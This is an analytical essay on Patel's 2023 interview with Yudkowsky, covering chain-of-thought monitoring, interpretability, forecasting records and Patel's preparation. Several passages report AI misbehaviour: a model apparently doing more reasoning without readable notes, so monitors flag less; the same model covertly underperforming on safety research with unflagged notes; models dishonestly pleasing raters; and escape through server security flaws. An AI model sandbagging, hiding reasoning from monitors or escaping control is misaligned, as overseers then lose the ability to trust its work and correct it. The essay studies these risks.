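Astra also relies less on writing out its reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning problem without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of a set of problems this way, Astra would solve about 68%.

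Part of the reason is probably a design change called *recurrent depth*. Astra sends its numbers through some of its layers more than once before it produces a word. This is a limited version of the hidden memory in Yudkowsky's question about the RNN. If the model in the example used all 100 of its layers twice, it could do 200 steps in one pass and would have to write out only one intermediate result instead of two. Companies have a strong commercial reason to use this design, because models that reuse layers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power in studies Kahn reports.

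Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, replied to critics that Astra's passes are no more than about twice as deep as GPT-4's. He expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on the design. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now forecasts the effects of AI, answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked Pachocki to help set an industry standard.

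A later study that Pachocki helped to supervise, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), partly supports him. It found that models do more reasoning without notes when they are better at predicting text, though some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their notes. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent. Yudkowsky had argued that good prediction requires thinking inside the network, and the evidence now favours him on this point.

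Two points support Patel. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in coded text, and thinks the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if a monitor relies partly on the notes to find misbehaviour, a model with less revealing notes will get fewer flags even if it behaves no better.

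*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when researchers gave it safety work. In a controlled test, Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on a task presented as safety research, and about 16% on a matching task presented as research on making models more capable. In most of the original sessions, its notes contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

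This may not have been a scheme. Marcus Williams, in a comment that thezvi reproduces, says there is no evidence of strategy and suggests that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly. Patel's argument is about plans, so it doesn't cover reluctance that never becomes a plan. Such reluctance could still do great harm in the alignment research that Patel hoped AI would take over.

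The companies' willingness to protect readable reasoning is also in doubt. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all co-wrote the 2025 paper. They had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to keep AI reasoning readable, according to Understanding AI, and think their dismissal was connected with this. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with their raising concerns.

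### Looking inside instead

If the notes become less useful, people will need to understand the network itself. *Interpretability* research tries to do this by working out what the computations inside a model do. Yudkowsky thought it was badly behind. He said that AI programs in 2001 were far easier to understand, and that he would have been more hopeful if more powerful versions of them had succeeded (0:59:56). Instead, engineers got results by adding layers to networks whose contents they couldn't explain.

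When Patel asks why he isn't more optimistic about interpretability, Yudkowsky again moves his hands, slowly to show progress in understanding and then very fast to show progress in ability (1:00:44). As a test, he asks whether by 2026 anyone will understand something inside a language model that an AI scientist of 2006 wouldn't have recognised. Researchers had recently found where a model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, but he dismisses this as the sort of thing people understood in 1956.

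Yudkowsky had put the question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. Under the rules of *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, a discovery counts only if its meaning was unfamiliar to both AI and cognitive science in 2006. This excludes spatial maps and older learning methods, even if someone finds them inside a language model. A 2025 update gives the ability to talk like a person as an example of what researchers would need to explain. With the market still open, bettors put the chance of success at 26%. Yudkowsky decides the result, so the figure is partly a guess about how he will judge.

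Anthropic's 2025 work probably doesn't meet Yudkowsky's standard. In that work, researchers found that Claude chooses a rhyme first and writes towards it, a strategy poets could have described in 2006. Claude's way of adding numbers is more surprising, but it combines estimating the sum with working out the last digit, and both ideas are familiar.

But the field could fail Yudkowsky's test, which is about scientific novelty, and still help with alignment. The idea of a villain was familiar in 2006, yet finding the "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o let OpenAI's researchers weaken it and suppress the model's bad behaviour. A reliable detector for lying would be very valuable even though lying is an old idea. So far, however, the research has produced few practical techniques for supervising models, according to Understanding AI.

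Patel points out that far more effort had gone into training GPT-4 than into understanding it, so nobody knew what an equal effort would achieve (1:01:47). Yudkowsky agrees that people should try. He proposes $10 billion in prizes, then raises it to $100 billion, and would like young physicists to work on this instead of string theory (1:02:11). He thinks prizes suit interpretability because people can check the results, which he doesn't believe about most alignment work. Patel expects alarm over GPT-5 to bring in that kind of effort (1:02:44). Yudkowsky would wait until someone had claimed the prizes before discussing whether to build anything smarter.

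Yudkowsky worries that someone who understood GPT-4 might know how to rebuild it much smaller (1:02:56). That would make the halt he wanted harder to enforce, since his plan in TIME relied on limiting computing power and tracking chips.

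## What did the theory predict short of doom, and how have those statements fared?

The interpretability question is one of the few forecasts in the interview with a deadline, and Patel wants more. When he asks for the odds that AI will kill or disempower everyone by 2025, Yudkowsky says he has refused for years to put probabilities on dates because trying makes him "stupider" (1:45:03). Patel explains that a few concrete predictions would help establish a track record (1:45:46). Later he complains that Yudkowsky's theory leads to the most remarkable prediction in the world but no earlier ones (2:32:45). He repeats this as the last of his reasons for doubting doom (3:27:12).

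Patel asks for evidence that Yudkowsky forecasts well and for a test of this particular theory. A good general forecasting record would not test the theory, because a careful forecaster can still be wrong about what goals AI systems will have.

### Why nobody collects on a bet that the world will end

Yudkowsky answers that until the world ends, people will "max out their track record" by betting that it won't (1:45:57). He has a point, since someone who correctly bets on doom can never collect. But survival is still evidence for lower estimates of the risk. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone each year and another gives it 0.1%. Each year of survival favours the second forecaster by 0.999 to 0.9, or about 1.11 to 1, and ten such years favour him by about 2.8 to 1. Yudkowsky gives no yearly figures, so his track record can't get worse or better in this way.

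Patel replies that it would be weird for two such different views to agree about everything until the last day (1:46:08). Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked hard for earlier disagreements, as Christiano describes in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (early 2022). They wanted claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could risk some surprising predictions, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days".

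In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky listed developments he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own: programmers routinely earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion on training one model, or the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect the salaries either, and expected the $10 trillion only after humanity had faced the danger. He was happy to bet on growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win until the end looked too close to leave time for four more years of progress.

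The item about growth partly answers Patel. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the highest rate the world economy has reached. If that happened and people were still in charge afterwards, Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden end would look much less plausible. So his view implies that some futures are less likely, though he never mentions this one to Patel.

### The economist who foresees only collapse

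Patel illustrates his objection with an economist who claims to have the best theory in his field (3:32:24) and says a depression will destroy civilisation within ten years. When somebody asks what will happen first, the economist answers that there are many possible paths, all ending in collapse. Patel says he would like to see some predictions before that (3:32:57).

Most people would agree with Patel about the economist, but partly because economies have recovered from every past depression, and people have no similar record of living safely alongside machines smarter than they are. The comparison works better for causes. A depression that bad would have a cause, perhaps failing banks, and an economist who understood it should know which figures would change early.

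Yudkowsky says that training causes systems to have wants their makers didn't intend. From this he could have predicted that weaker systems would learn to please their raters dishonestly, and he came close when he asked Patel about manipulating people into a thumbs up. Williams and colleagues later found this behavior. But he gave no probability for it, and many researchers who didn't expect doom also expected such faults, so the finding doesn't help us choose between his view and theirs.

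### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky's main defence is that the end of a process can be easier to foresee than the path. Someone who plays against AlphaGo can predict that it will reach a winning position without knowing how (2:33:30), though Yudkowsky says that predicting the future is "not quite like that". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that if we can't predict next year, we can't predict anything later. But AlphaGo's programmers gave it the goal of winning under fixed rules, and anyone who doubted its strength could watch it play again. It beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Patel and Yudkowsky disagree about what goals future AI systems will have, and there are no earlier results to check.

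Patel wants something like Arthur Eddington's test of relativity (3:30:52). (He says special relativity, but Eddington's 1919 eclipse observations tested the general theory.) Yudkowsky answers that not all good theories work that way (3:37:03). Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to work out where to look for Neptune. But natural selection rarely lets you describe an animal's organs beforehand, though it explains them very well once you have seen them, and he thinks this is partly why people resisted it.

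He is right that a theory can earn belief mainly by explaining what people already know. But Darwin could explain fossils, the odd species found on islands, the results of breeding pigeons and much else, while Yudkowsky's account of how training shapes motives rested mostly on one case, human evolution. Darwin also made at least one famous prediction. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and concluded that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach it. Zoologists described the moth in 1903.

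In one of his best answers of the interview, Patel recalls that the Roman poet Lucretius wrote down a precursor of natural selection, and suggests that our understanding of intelligence is about as mature as that (3:38:54). Lucretius was partly right, but nobody could have used his poem to predict anything definite about the future of a species. Yudkowsky's theory could likewise be broadly right and still be too vague to support near-certainty.

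### A perfect agent that no computer can run

Yudkowsky disagrees about how mature the theory is. He thinks intelligence is not that complicated (3:28:29), and when Patel asks for the pseudocode, he offers AIXI, which Patel hasn't heard of. AIXI is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

AIXI starts with every computer program that could be generating what it observes. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program of 10 bits begins with 1,024 times the weight of one of 20 bits. The agent discards the programs that its observations contradict, then chooses the actions that would bring the most reward, on average, across the programs that remain. A real computer can't do this, because there are infinitely many programs to try.

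Patel compares this to asking someone in the 1800s how powerful a fusion bomb would be, and having him point at the sun (3:29:55). The comparison is fair, because the sun shows that fusion can release enormous energy but not how much a bomb would release. Yudkowsky admits that the course of AI progress depends on details that don't easily follow from the general theory (3:30:42).

Patel could have added that whoever defines the AIXI agent chooses its reward, and the mathematics then describes how to maximize it. AIXI therefore doesn't help answer what goals gradient descent will put into a network, which is what the two men disagree about.

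### "You don't know that"

Yudkowsky says he challenges other people's overly narrow theories until those theories fail, rather than making bold forecasts (3:27:40). He says many of his successes began with someone whose theory put a development 30 years away. He told them they didn't know that, and the development came sooner (2:23:49).

This is a respectable way to be right, but it works only when things arrive early. Yudkowsky has sometimes expected things too soon. He says the pace of AI surprised him around 2015 to 2017, that things then slowed down (2:10:23), and that events have lately taken longer than he expected (1:57:08).

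Refuting a narrow theory also leaves you not knowing what will happen, so Yudkowsky still needs the lottery argument to predict doom. Patel recognizes this and says he would give Yudkowsky credit as a calm agnostic, but that a strong claim about the death of humanity needs a theory that forecasts better than other people's (2:25:24).

Yudkowsky asks in return which theory did better at predicting the last three years (2:33:30). Patel mentions scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training (3:35:35). Yudkowsky objects that they predicted the loss but not the abilities, and that he knows of nobody who predicted those in advance (3:35:50). This was mostly fair as a description of the field, but OpenAI had reported an exception about two weeks before the recording. Its technical report on GPT-4 says that the company had predicted the model's success rate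 on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, but that other abilities remained hard to predict.

### What they said and what happened

A few statements in the interview are definite enough to compare with events up to October 2026.

| Statement | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave it 8% | 1:46:15 | Two companies' models reached gold standard in July 2025 |
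| Yudkowsky: GPT-5 more likely than not won't end the world | 0:03:32 | Right. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 |
| Yudkowsky: no longer willing to say that GPT-6 won't end the world | 0:37:47 | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the world is still here |
| Yudkowsky: GPT-4 went further than he thought adding layers would go | 0:37:47 | He admits the miss himself |
| Patel: GPT-5 will cause so much alarm that people put as much effort into problems like interpretability as went into training GPT-4 | 1:02:44 | No such alarm followed GPT-5. The attack on Hugging Face caused one a year later |
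| Patel: an AI disaster as plain as Hiroshima may come before GPT-7 | 1:32:40 | Nothing on that scale so far |
| Yudkowsky: AI might stay near human level "for a while" | 0:57:28 | Three and a half years, if GPT-4 counts, but he gave no length |

Yudkowsky gets little credit for predicting that we would probably survive GPT-5, because almost everybody expected to, and he may even lose some. If his "more than 50%" meant 60%, someone who had put survival at 99.9% gave the actual outcome about 1.7 times the probability he did. If it meant 95%, the difference is trivial.

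His remark about GPT-6 isn't a forecast, because someone can decline to rule out an outcome and still think it very unlikely. The name is also a poor guide to what he had in mind, because OpenAI decided only later which model to call GPT-6. Five weeks is also a short time in which to test the remark.

Patel expected GPT-5 to be "100x what Sydney Bing was" and to prompt more work on safety, but it was the attack on Hugging Face that led OpenAI to shift computing power to safety. He was closer in predicting that failures would bring more effort, though it came later than he expected.

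Yudkowsky makes no testable prediction about the size of future jumps. When Patel asks whether progress will continue as before or whether some version will leap ahead, he answers "Yes" (2:21:37). He then describes several ways a leap could happen, such as a new kind of network or one key ability that unlocks many others, and says this amounts to "I don't know".

### Gold in July 2025

The Olympiad is an annual contest for school pupils, with six hard problems over two days. Yudkowsky and Christiano first exchanged probabilities in November 2021, and Christiano then wrote down the terms, which required an AI built before the contest to earn a gold medal under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano had considered his figure of 8% carefully. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" and apparently didn't raise it when Christiano invited him to, so Christiano treated it as exactly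 16%. By the time of the interview, prediction markets put the chance at about 30%, and Yudkowsky still thought Christiano would probably win (1:46:15).

OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Math Olympiad on 19 July 2025, as a comment under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* recorded that day. Its model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, with marks from the contest's own graders. Traders had argued about what would count, and one wrote on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* that he would concede if there was a credible public announcement about an AI built before 15 July. The market eventually resolved to yes, and a comment under Christiano's post reports that he confirmed it.

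Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by 2 to 1. Forecasters often score themselves by squared error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible:

- Yudkowsky: (1 − 0.16)² = 0.71
- Christiano: (1 − 0.08)² = 0.85

Both scores are bad, since a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's forecast would have been better, but only by a ratio of 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1.

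Christiano had promised Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a win, which means doubling the odds that Yudkowsky is the one to trust. Someone who gave a 1% chance to Yudkowsky's whole outlook being right and Christiano's wrong would move to about 2% after one win, and would need about seven independent wins to reach 50%. Christiano said that such updates are slow and that he would have liked a bigger set of bets.

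Even one doubling is too generous if the question is doom, because it assumes that the two forecasts followed from the two theories. Christiano wrote that he was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. One commenter's forecast at the time, 30%, beat Yudkowsky's by almost as much as Yudkowsky's beat Christiano's. When another reader asked the commenter why, the reply was that it was "just an intuition" that the problem would be easier than most people thought.

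Christiano said in advance that a gold would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. A faster takeoff would leave less time to correct mistakes, so the result bears a little on the danger. But we learn hardly anything about a model's goals from whether it can prove theorems.

Christiano also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years, and none did. In 2025 the hardest was problem 6, which neither gold-winning model solved. A Google DeepMind system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but under the definition Christiano had fixed beforehand, the hardest problem that year was number 3, which the system failed to solve. Yudkowsky gave no figure for this claim, so the result doesn't count for or against him.

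### Who won the argument with Robin Hanson?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, and in June 2011 they debated live at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They disagreed about what Yudkowsky called FOOM. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as saying that an AI was likely to improve so fast, over weeks or even hours, that it became far smarter than anything else around.

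Yudkowsky describes a different part of the debate to Patel. He says Hanson expected many separate systems, each hand-built for one field and full of human knowledge, while he himself expected a carefully designed system with several parts that would learn from data. Engineers succeeded with an even simpler method, just adding layers. He concludes that the outcome was further from Hanson's position than his own prediction was, and that the real winner was Gwern Branwen, an essayist who argued early that bigger networks would keep gaining abilities (1:48:41).

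Yudkowsky deserves credit for this, because one language model can now write programs, letters and poems. But he judges the debate by the issue on which he did best. FOOM hasn't happened. Since 2008, AI has advanced over years, at several competing companies, through very expensive training runs, which looks more like what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky can say that FOOM is still to come, so the main question remains open.

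Hanson also made a large error in expecting the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has progressed much faster than uploading. The LessWrong review of the debate, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, still judged that Hanson "probably does a little better" on the predictions one can check. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that the reviewer had read Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson wouldn't have accepted.

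According to another comment there, Hanson puts the chance of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky puts it above 99%. If their records are roughly equal, we can't use them to decide which figure to believe. The figures don't quite measure the same thing, though, because Hanson may accept a future in which AIs replace humans, which Yudkowsky would call doom.

### The miss on deep learning

Patel asks whether Yudkowsky saw deep learning coming as the main approach to AI, and he says no (3:36:44). He compares predicting that to predicting an animal's organs from natural selection. The comparison only partly excuses the miss, because by his own account the development matters a great deal to alignment. He says the success of simply adding layers made everything "a lot more grim" (0:58:45).

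Patel finds it odd that so many surprises have left Yudkowsky's basic conclusion unchanged, and he compares this to a witch trial in which every result proves guilt (0:59:38, 1:50:18). Yudkowsky has a defense, since AI that was easier to understand would have made him more hopeful. He has also changed his plans. He once hoped the first AI could carry out what a wiser humanity would want, but he now calls that a stupid idea even for its time (1:50:36).

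Patel also asks whether errors in Yudkowsky's model should make him less sure of doom. Yudkowsky grants that it has many, but says that when your model of rockets is lousy, the rocket doesn't usually go twice as far on half the fuel (1:51:07). GPT-4 fits this argument poorly, because his model of deep learning was lousy and the networks worked much better than it implied. The surprise was about ability, not safety, but it shows that ignorance doesn't always make engineering go worse than expected.

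Yudkowsky says that anyone can find people with better records than his, and names Branwen and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, but adds that they are not "telling you that you're safe" (1:48:41). In May 2023 Legg signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, though someone can sign that and still think survival likely. Patel raises Ilya Sutskever, who foresaw what large networks could do and was less pessimistic (3:42:43). Yudkowsky says he would accept a debate with Sutskever, and admits that he himself specialised in "doom rather than LLMs" (3:43:06).

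*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on the bad parts of Yudkowsky's earlier record because its author thought newcomers to the movement tended not to know about them. The author had the impression that a "dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and chose the examples on that basis. Christiano has brought up Yudkowsky's lost bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, and his expectation that real AI would come from a small group rather than a large industry.

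Yudkowsky can counter these with his decision to start working on alignment in 2001, because he thought it would predictably become an emergency (3:35:50). Very few people agreed with him then, but he was right that it would become an urgent problem. By 2026, the companies building AI were holding back models because of how they behaved. Patel never denied that alignment would be urgent, and a person can believe that while expecting the problem to be solved.

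## How well prepared was the challenge, and why did listeners value it?

The transcript shows that Patel knew Yudkowsky's writing well and brought good objections, but he often had no reply once Yudkowsky had answered them. He also failed to get many testable predictions out of Yudkowsky, but we can't infer much about his preparation from that, because Paul Christiano, who knew the subject far better, had failed too.

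### What Patel had read

In early 2023 people knew Patel as a generalist. *Dwarkesh Patel* (2023), a February podcast episode on which he was the guest, introduced him as someone who interviewed scientists, historians, economists and founders. By the end of March he could quote Scott Aaronson's recent blog post on orthogonality and argue from scaling laws and the idea that training finds simple solutions. He also knew Yudkowsky's older argument about the leap from chimpanzees to humans (2:20:24) and even one of Yudkowsky's less popular novellas (3:46:46).

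Patel had also just interviewed Ilya Sutskever, but that interview helped Yudkowsky's case more than Patel's. Sutskever had told Patel that to predict the next word, a model has to predict the world that produces it. Yudkowsky used this remark against Patel's argument that a model's thoughts are readable (0:53:30).

Patel's claim that checking is easier than inventing also had a good precedent. In June 2022 Christiano had published a long list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, in which he made much the same point about research in almost any field. Patel may have got the claim from there. He had much less time to prepare his questions about the proposed halt, because Yudkowsky's TIME article had appeared only the day before.

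Patel's best follow-up was about nuclear weapons. He asked why the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided a nuclear war (1:30:17). Yudkowsky said that neither side wanted one, that everyone had seen the ruined cities, and that both sides understood which steps would lead to war. Patel replied that no country wants a misaligned AI either, and that an early disaster might make the danger just as plain. Yudkowsky asked him to guess the answer to that, and Patel guessed that the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to kill everybody (1:33:07). Yudkowsky more or less agreed.

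Yudkowsky then compared AI to imaginary nuclear weapons that spit out more gold the larger they get, until one ignites the atmosphere at a size nobody can calculate beforehand. Patel pointed out that uranium also offers something valuable, cheap energy, yet other countries still tried to stop Iran from enriching it (1:34:50). Yudkowsky replied that people know which machines are dangerous in the case of uranium, but nobody knows how many graphics processors it takes to build an AI that kills everyone. Patel's objections had drawn out a clearer claim than the one Yudkowsky started with, and one more useful to lawmakers.

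Patel also asked useful questions that were not about winning the argument. For example, he asked whether Yudkowsky, who bases much of his pessimism on how the AI companies behave, had tried to explain his case to the heads of those companies (3:25:57). Yudkowsky had not, apart from a couple of conversations with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, because he expected them to dislike him and thought things "could always be worse".

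Patel's last question was how somebody could work out for themselves what to work on, since Yudkowsky had been unable to tell young people this in an earlier interview (3:56:19). Yudkowsky spent most of his reply, which lasted several minutes, on how to tell good alignment work from bad. He advised distrusting any proposal that is all mechanism, with no single insight you can state separately, because inventors of perpetual motion machines also keep adding parts until they can't see why the machine fails. He recommended reading how biologists in the 1960s gave up the hope that natural selection would produce pleasant results. If Patel had asked this in the first hour, he could have used the answer in the longer argument about checking an AI's plans, which starts at 1:07:15.

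### Where the replies ran out

Patel had three notable gaps in his knowledge. Yudkowsky had hoped Patel knew logical decision theory (1:13:35), but he didn't, and few interviewers would have. His unfamiliarity with AIXI is more surprising, since it is a standard example in writing about AI risk. The gap that weakened his argument most was about recurrent networks, the usual way to process text before transformers. When the question of adding one came up (0:51:09), he said he didn't know enough about how it would fit in, so he never pointed out that the question helped his own case.

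Patel also seemed unready for some familiar replies. He doubted that GPT-6 could escape through a chat window, because it would have to send terabytes of its own weights (1:05:08). Yudkowsky suggested that it might find a security flaw in its servers, and Patel said "fair enough". Hacking is about the first escape route anyone in this field would think of. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in 2026, though not to copy themselves.

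Patel and Yudkowsky first discussed evolution for about thirteen minutes, and Patel argued throughout that people still have children. He did not raise Quintin Pope's objection about genomes and minds, although it had been published in March.

Patel sometimes didn't follow up on a surprising answer. He mentioned that the head of the leading AI company had credited Yudkowsky with doing the most to speed up AI, and in the same question he asked what track record should persuade anyone (1:53:03). Yudkowsky addressed the two points separately. On the first, he said that when you warn people about a danger, some of them conclude that the dangerous thing must be powerful and rush to build it. He conceded that his warnings may have left the world with less time, but said that giving them was still right. Patel could have spent half an hour on that admission, but he moved on to ask what the last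 five years had been like for Yudkowsky.

He was more persistent with points he had put aside:

| Point | Put aside at | What Patel did later |
|---|---|---|
| Why an AI's drives should exclude humans | 0:24:31 | Made it the fourth of his closing reasons (3:02:15) |
| Whether parents would give up their children's DNA | 0:37:35 | Suggested a poll (3:10:33) |
| Whether a concrete alignment plan would be easy to judge | 0:46:32 | Repeated the claim without an example (1:15:09) |
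| Whether people can learn from failures as fast as AI improves | 0:49:35 | Said he would think about it, but never came back to it |
| Logical decision theory | 1:20:01 | Dropped it |

The poll was a good idea because the two men had spent several minutes guessing what ordinary parents would do, and asking a few hundred of them would have been better. Yudkowsky objected that his Twitter followers were an odd sample, and that those willing to read a 4,000-character question would be odder still. Patel said his own followers were probably weird too, but offered to run the poll if Yudkowsky sent him the wording.

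Patel's other habit was to propose things he wouldn't defend. Twice in two minutes he offered a hopeful possibility and added that he wasn't calling it the likeliest one (0:21:56, 0:23:19). This is honest, and someone arguing against near-certainty is entitled to list possibilities, but it left Yudkowsky free to dismiss both. When Yudkowsky finally demanded a single goal that Patel did believe in, Patel could offer only the zoo. Elsewhere Patel said he disagreed without giving a reason, as he did about the lottery (3:33:51), even though he had a good objection available.

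So he was well prepared to interview Yudkowsky but less well prepared to debate him, and from 2:35:00 onwards he was debating him.

### How Patel says he prepares

Patel's published accounts of his method come from later years, so they don't show how long he spent preparing for this episode. In a progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast from about August 2024, he wrote that he spent two weeks on each guest. He also thought the AI interviews he had done since writing his essay on scaling in late 2023 were "far better" than the earlier ones, which suggests he would place the Yudkowsky interview in the weaker group.

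Patel doubted that he could get better at interviewing without publishing ideas of his own, and wondered whether reading piles of material to find questions was a good use of time. He considered spending the two weeks writing up his own view of the guest's most interesting question, then asking the guest to explain why Patel was a moron. The Yudkowsky interview already has roughly this form, except that Patel hadn't written up his view first. Writing out "the AI might want to keep us" would probably have made him ask, hours before Yudkowsky did, what exactly the AI would want.

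Patel (2026), in *How I prep for interviews*, says he spends about a week preparing for each guest. For a historian, he reads the books and notes down questions. AI is harder because there is no textbook, so he first has to find out what to read. He makes flashcards and, where he can, codes important algorithms himself, because that exposes what he hasn't understood. Even so, he was days into preparing for Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, before he noticed that he didn't understand how training could use a reward from outside the network to determine which of the network's numbers to change. The gaps that Yudkowsky found in 2023 were similar, but Patel discovered them during the interview.

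Patel also says that doing the podcast has trained him to get the guest to make a point and then push back, rather than make assertions himself. With Yudkowsky he did nearly the opposite. He said "I claim" or "I would claim" at least six times, and for long stretches Yudkowsky asked the questions. This exposed Patel's weak points, but it also forced Yudkowsky to answer a definite position.

Other accounts of Patel's preparation are flattering, but they date from after the Yudkowsky interview. Mercury's *Deep Dives* quotes him as saying that for an interview with Hassabis he would read most of DeepMind's recent papers and talk to a dozen AI researchers. The publication Every reported in 2024 that he had recently started using language models to prepare. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Gwern Branwen says that Patel "prepared thoroughly" for their conversation in August 2024 and rates him above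 more famous interviewers who cover AI. Branwen already liked Patel and wanted to help his podcast, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he knows the subject well enough to notice poor preparation.

Patel's only direct verdict on the Yudkowsky episode is in his notes for it. He writes that he spent four hours trying to come up with reasons why AI might not kill us all, and that Yudkowsky "explained why I was wrong", which is probably a joke at his own expense. He also points listeners to the part about why he still thinks doom is unlikely, which is a slightly bolder statement than anything he says in the recording.

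### What listeners wrote

Someone who shared the recording on the Effective Altruism Forum called it the most accessible and in-depth introduction to Yudkowsky's thinking they had seen. They said it had taught them his views more efficiently than his essays had and was easier to engage with, "though not very easy". Some admirers consider this the most substantive of Yudkowsky's 2023 interviews. They may be right, but comments from the time don't establish that, and the forum post comes closest to supporting it.

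The same person hoped that future discussions would involve "more competent and knowledgeable participants", and suggested the economist Tyler Cowen or Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta and a well-known sceptic about AI doom. When somebody recommended a website that answers common questions about AI safety, this person replied that they already knew some people cleverer than themselves were very worried about AI and others weren't, so another statement of either view wouldn't help. They wanted people with different intuitions to test the claims, so that they could find out which assumptions the disagreement came from.

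That probably best explains what Patel's interview offered. Someone who shares his doubts can hear them put to Yudkowsky and find out which ones survive his answers. But it also explains why some listeners wanted a stronger opponent. When Patel gives up on a point, they can't tell whether the point was bad or he had run out of things to say.

Listeners on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, were more divided. One was "really extremely happy" with the episode but worried about how Yudkowsky's publicity campaign was going. Another wished he had spent the time writing a complete paper, with definitions and references, that people could cite and attack. A third was exasperated by searching the transcript for new arguments, because speech doesn't even have correct grammar. Someone proposed paying a co-author to turn the ideas into papers. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares partly met these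 wishes by putting the argument in order, but it is for the general public and was not peer-reviewed.

One listener was unsure what Yudkowsky meant by making humans smarter, and asked whether he meant new drugs, higher productivity or something else. Yudkowsky had described a treatment based on proteins (0:41:32), but in the middle of an answer about something else. At 1:38:06, Patel said he hadn't realised how much of Yudkowsky's hope depended on this idea. He could have asked then how it would work and what it would take, but he asked only what the alternatives were.

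These few comments come from people who already cared enough about AI risk to post on a specialist forum, and nobody seems to have surveyed the wider audience. They show what some well-informed listeners got out of the interview, but not how most people thought it compared with the others.

### Bankless, Fridman and Klein

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, the hosts of Bankless, interviewed Yudkowsky in February 2023. They abandoned their agenda partway through because, after hearing that humanity would probably die, they saw no point in the remaining questions. Adams said in his introduction that he didn't know enough to disagree with anything Yudkowsky had said, and that he and Hoffman had been "caught flat-footed".

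The Bankless hosts mostly asked Yudkowsky to explain his ideas, which helped newcomers. When they asked what a superintelligence is, he compared it to the stock market. An ordinary investor who thinks Microsoft's share price is wrong is nearly always mistaken, because the price already reflects whatever he knows. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage over all of humanity in every kind of decision. Yudkowsky also described how an AI might start to kill people, by emailing instructions to a laboratory that makes proteins to order. Patel takes all of this for granted and never asks how the killing would happen. A beginner would do better to start with Bankless and then hear Patel's objections.

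Lex Fridman's interview, *#368* (2023), runs 202 minutes, about forty fewer than Patel's. It came out on 30 March, the day Patel recorded his own, so Patel had little chance to build on it. For a long stretch, Yudkowsky asks Fridman to imagine being shut in a box by aliens who think far more slowly than he does, and to say how he would get out. The exercise gives listeners a good sense of what an advantage in speed would mean, but it has Fridman working through Yudkowsky's scenario, whereas Patel makes Yudkowsky respond to objections.

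Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* interviewed Yudkowsky in October 2025, after the book came out, and pressed a version of Patel's main argument, that companies can already get their systems to do roughly what people want most of the time, so perhaps they can keep correcting the systems as these improve. One LessWrong member thought it was close to the ideal Yudkowsky interview for outsiders, because Klein was sceptical but sympathetic and covered every important point without getting stuck on any. Another spent most of it "tearing my hair out", and said a friend who liked Klein couldn't follow Yudkowsky's answers. Someone else reported that their girlfriend's boss, who had started with no opinion, found it convincing.

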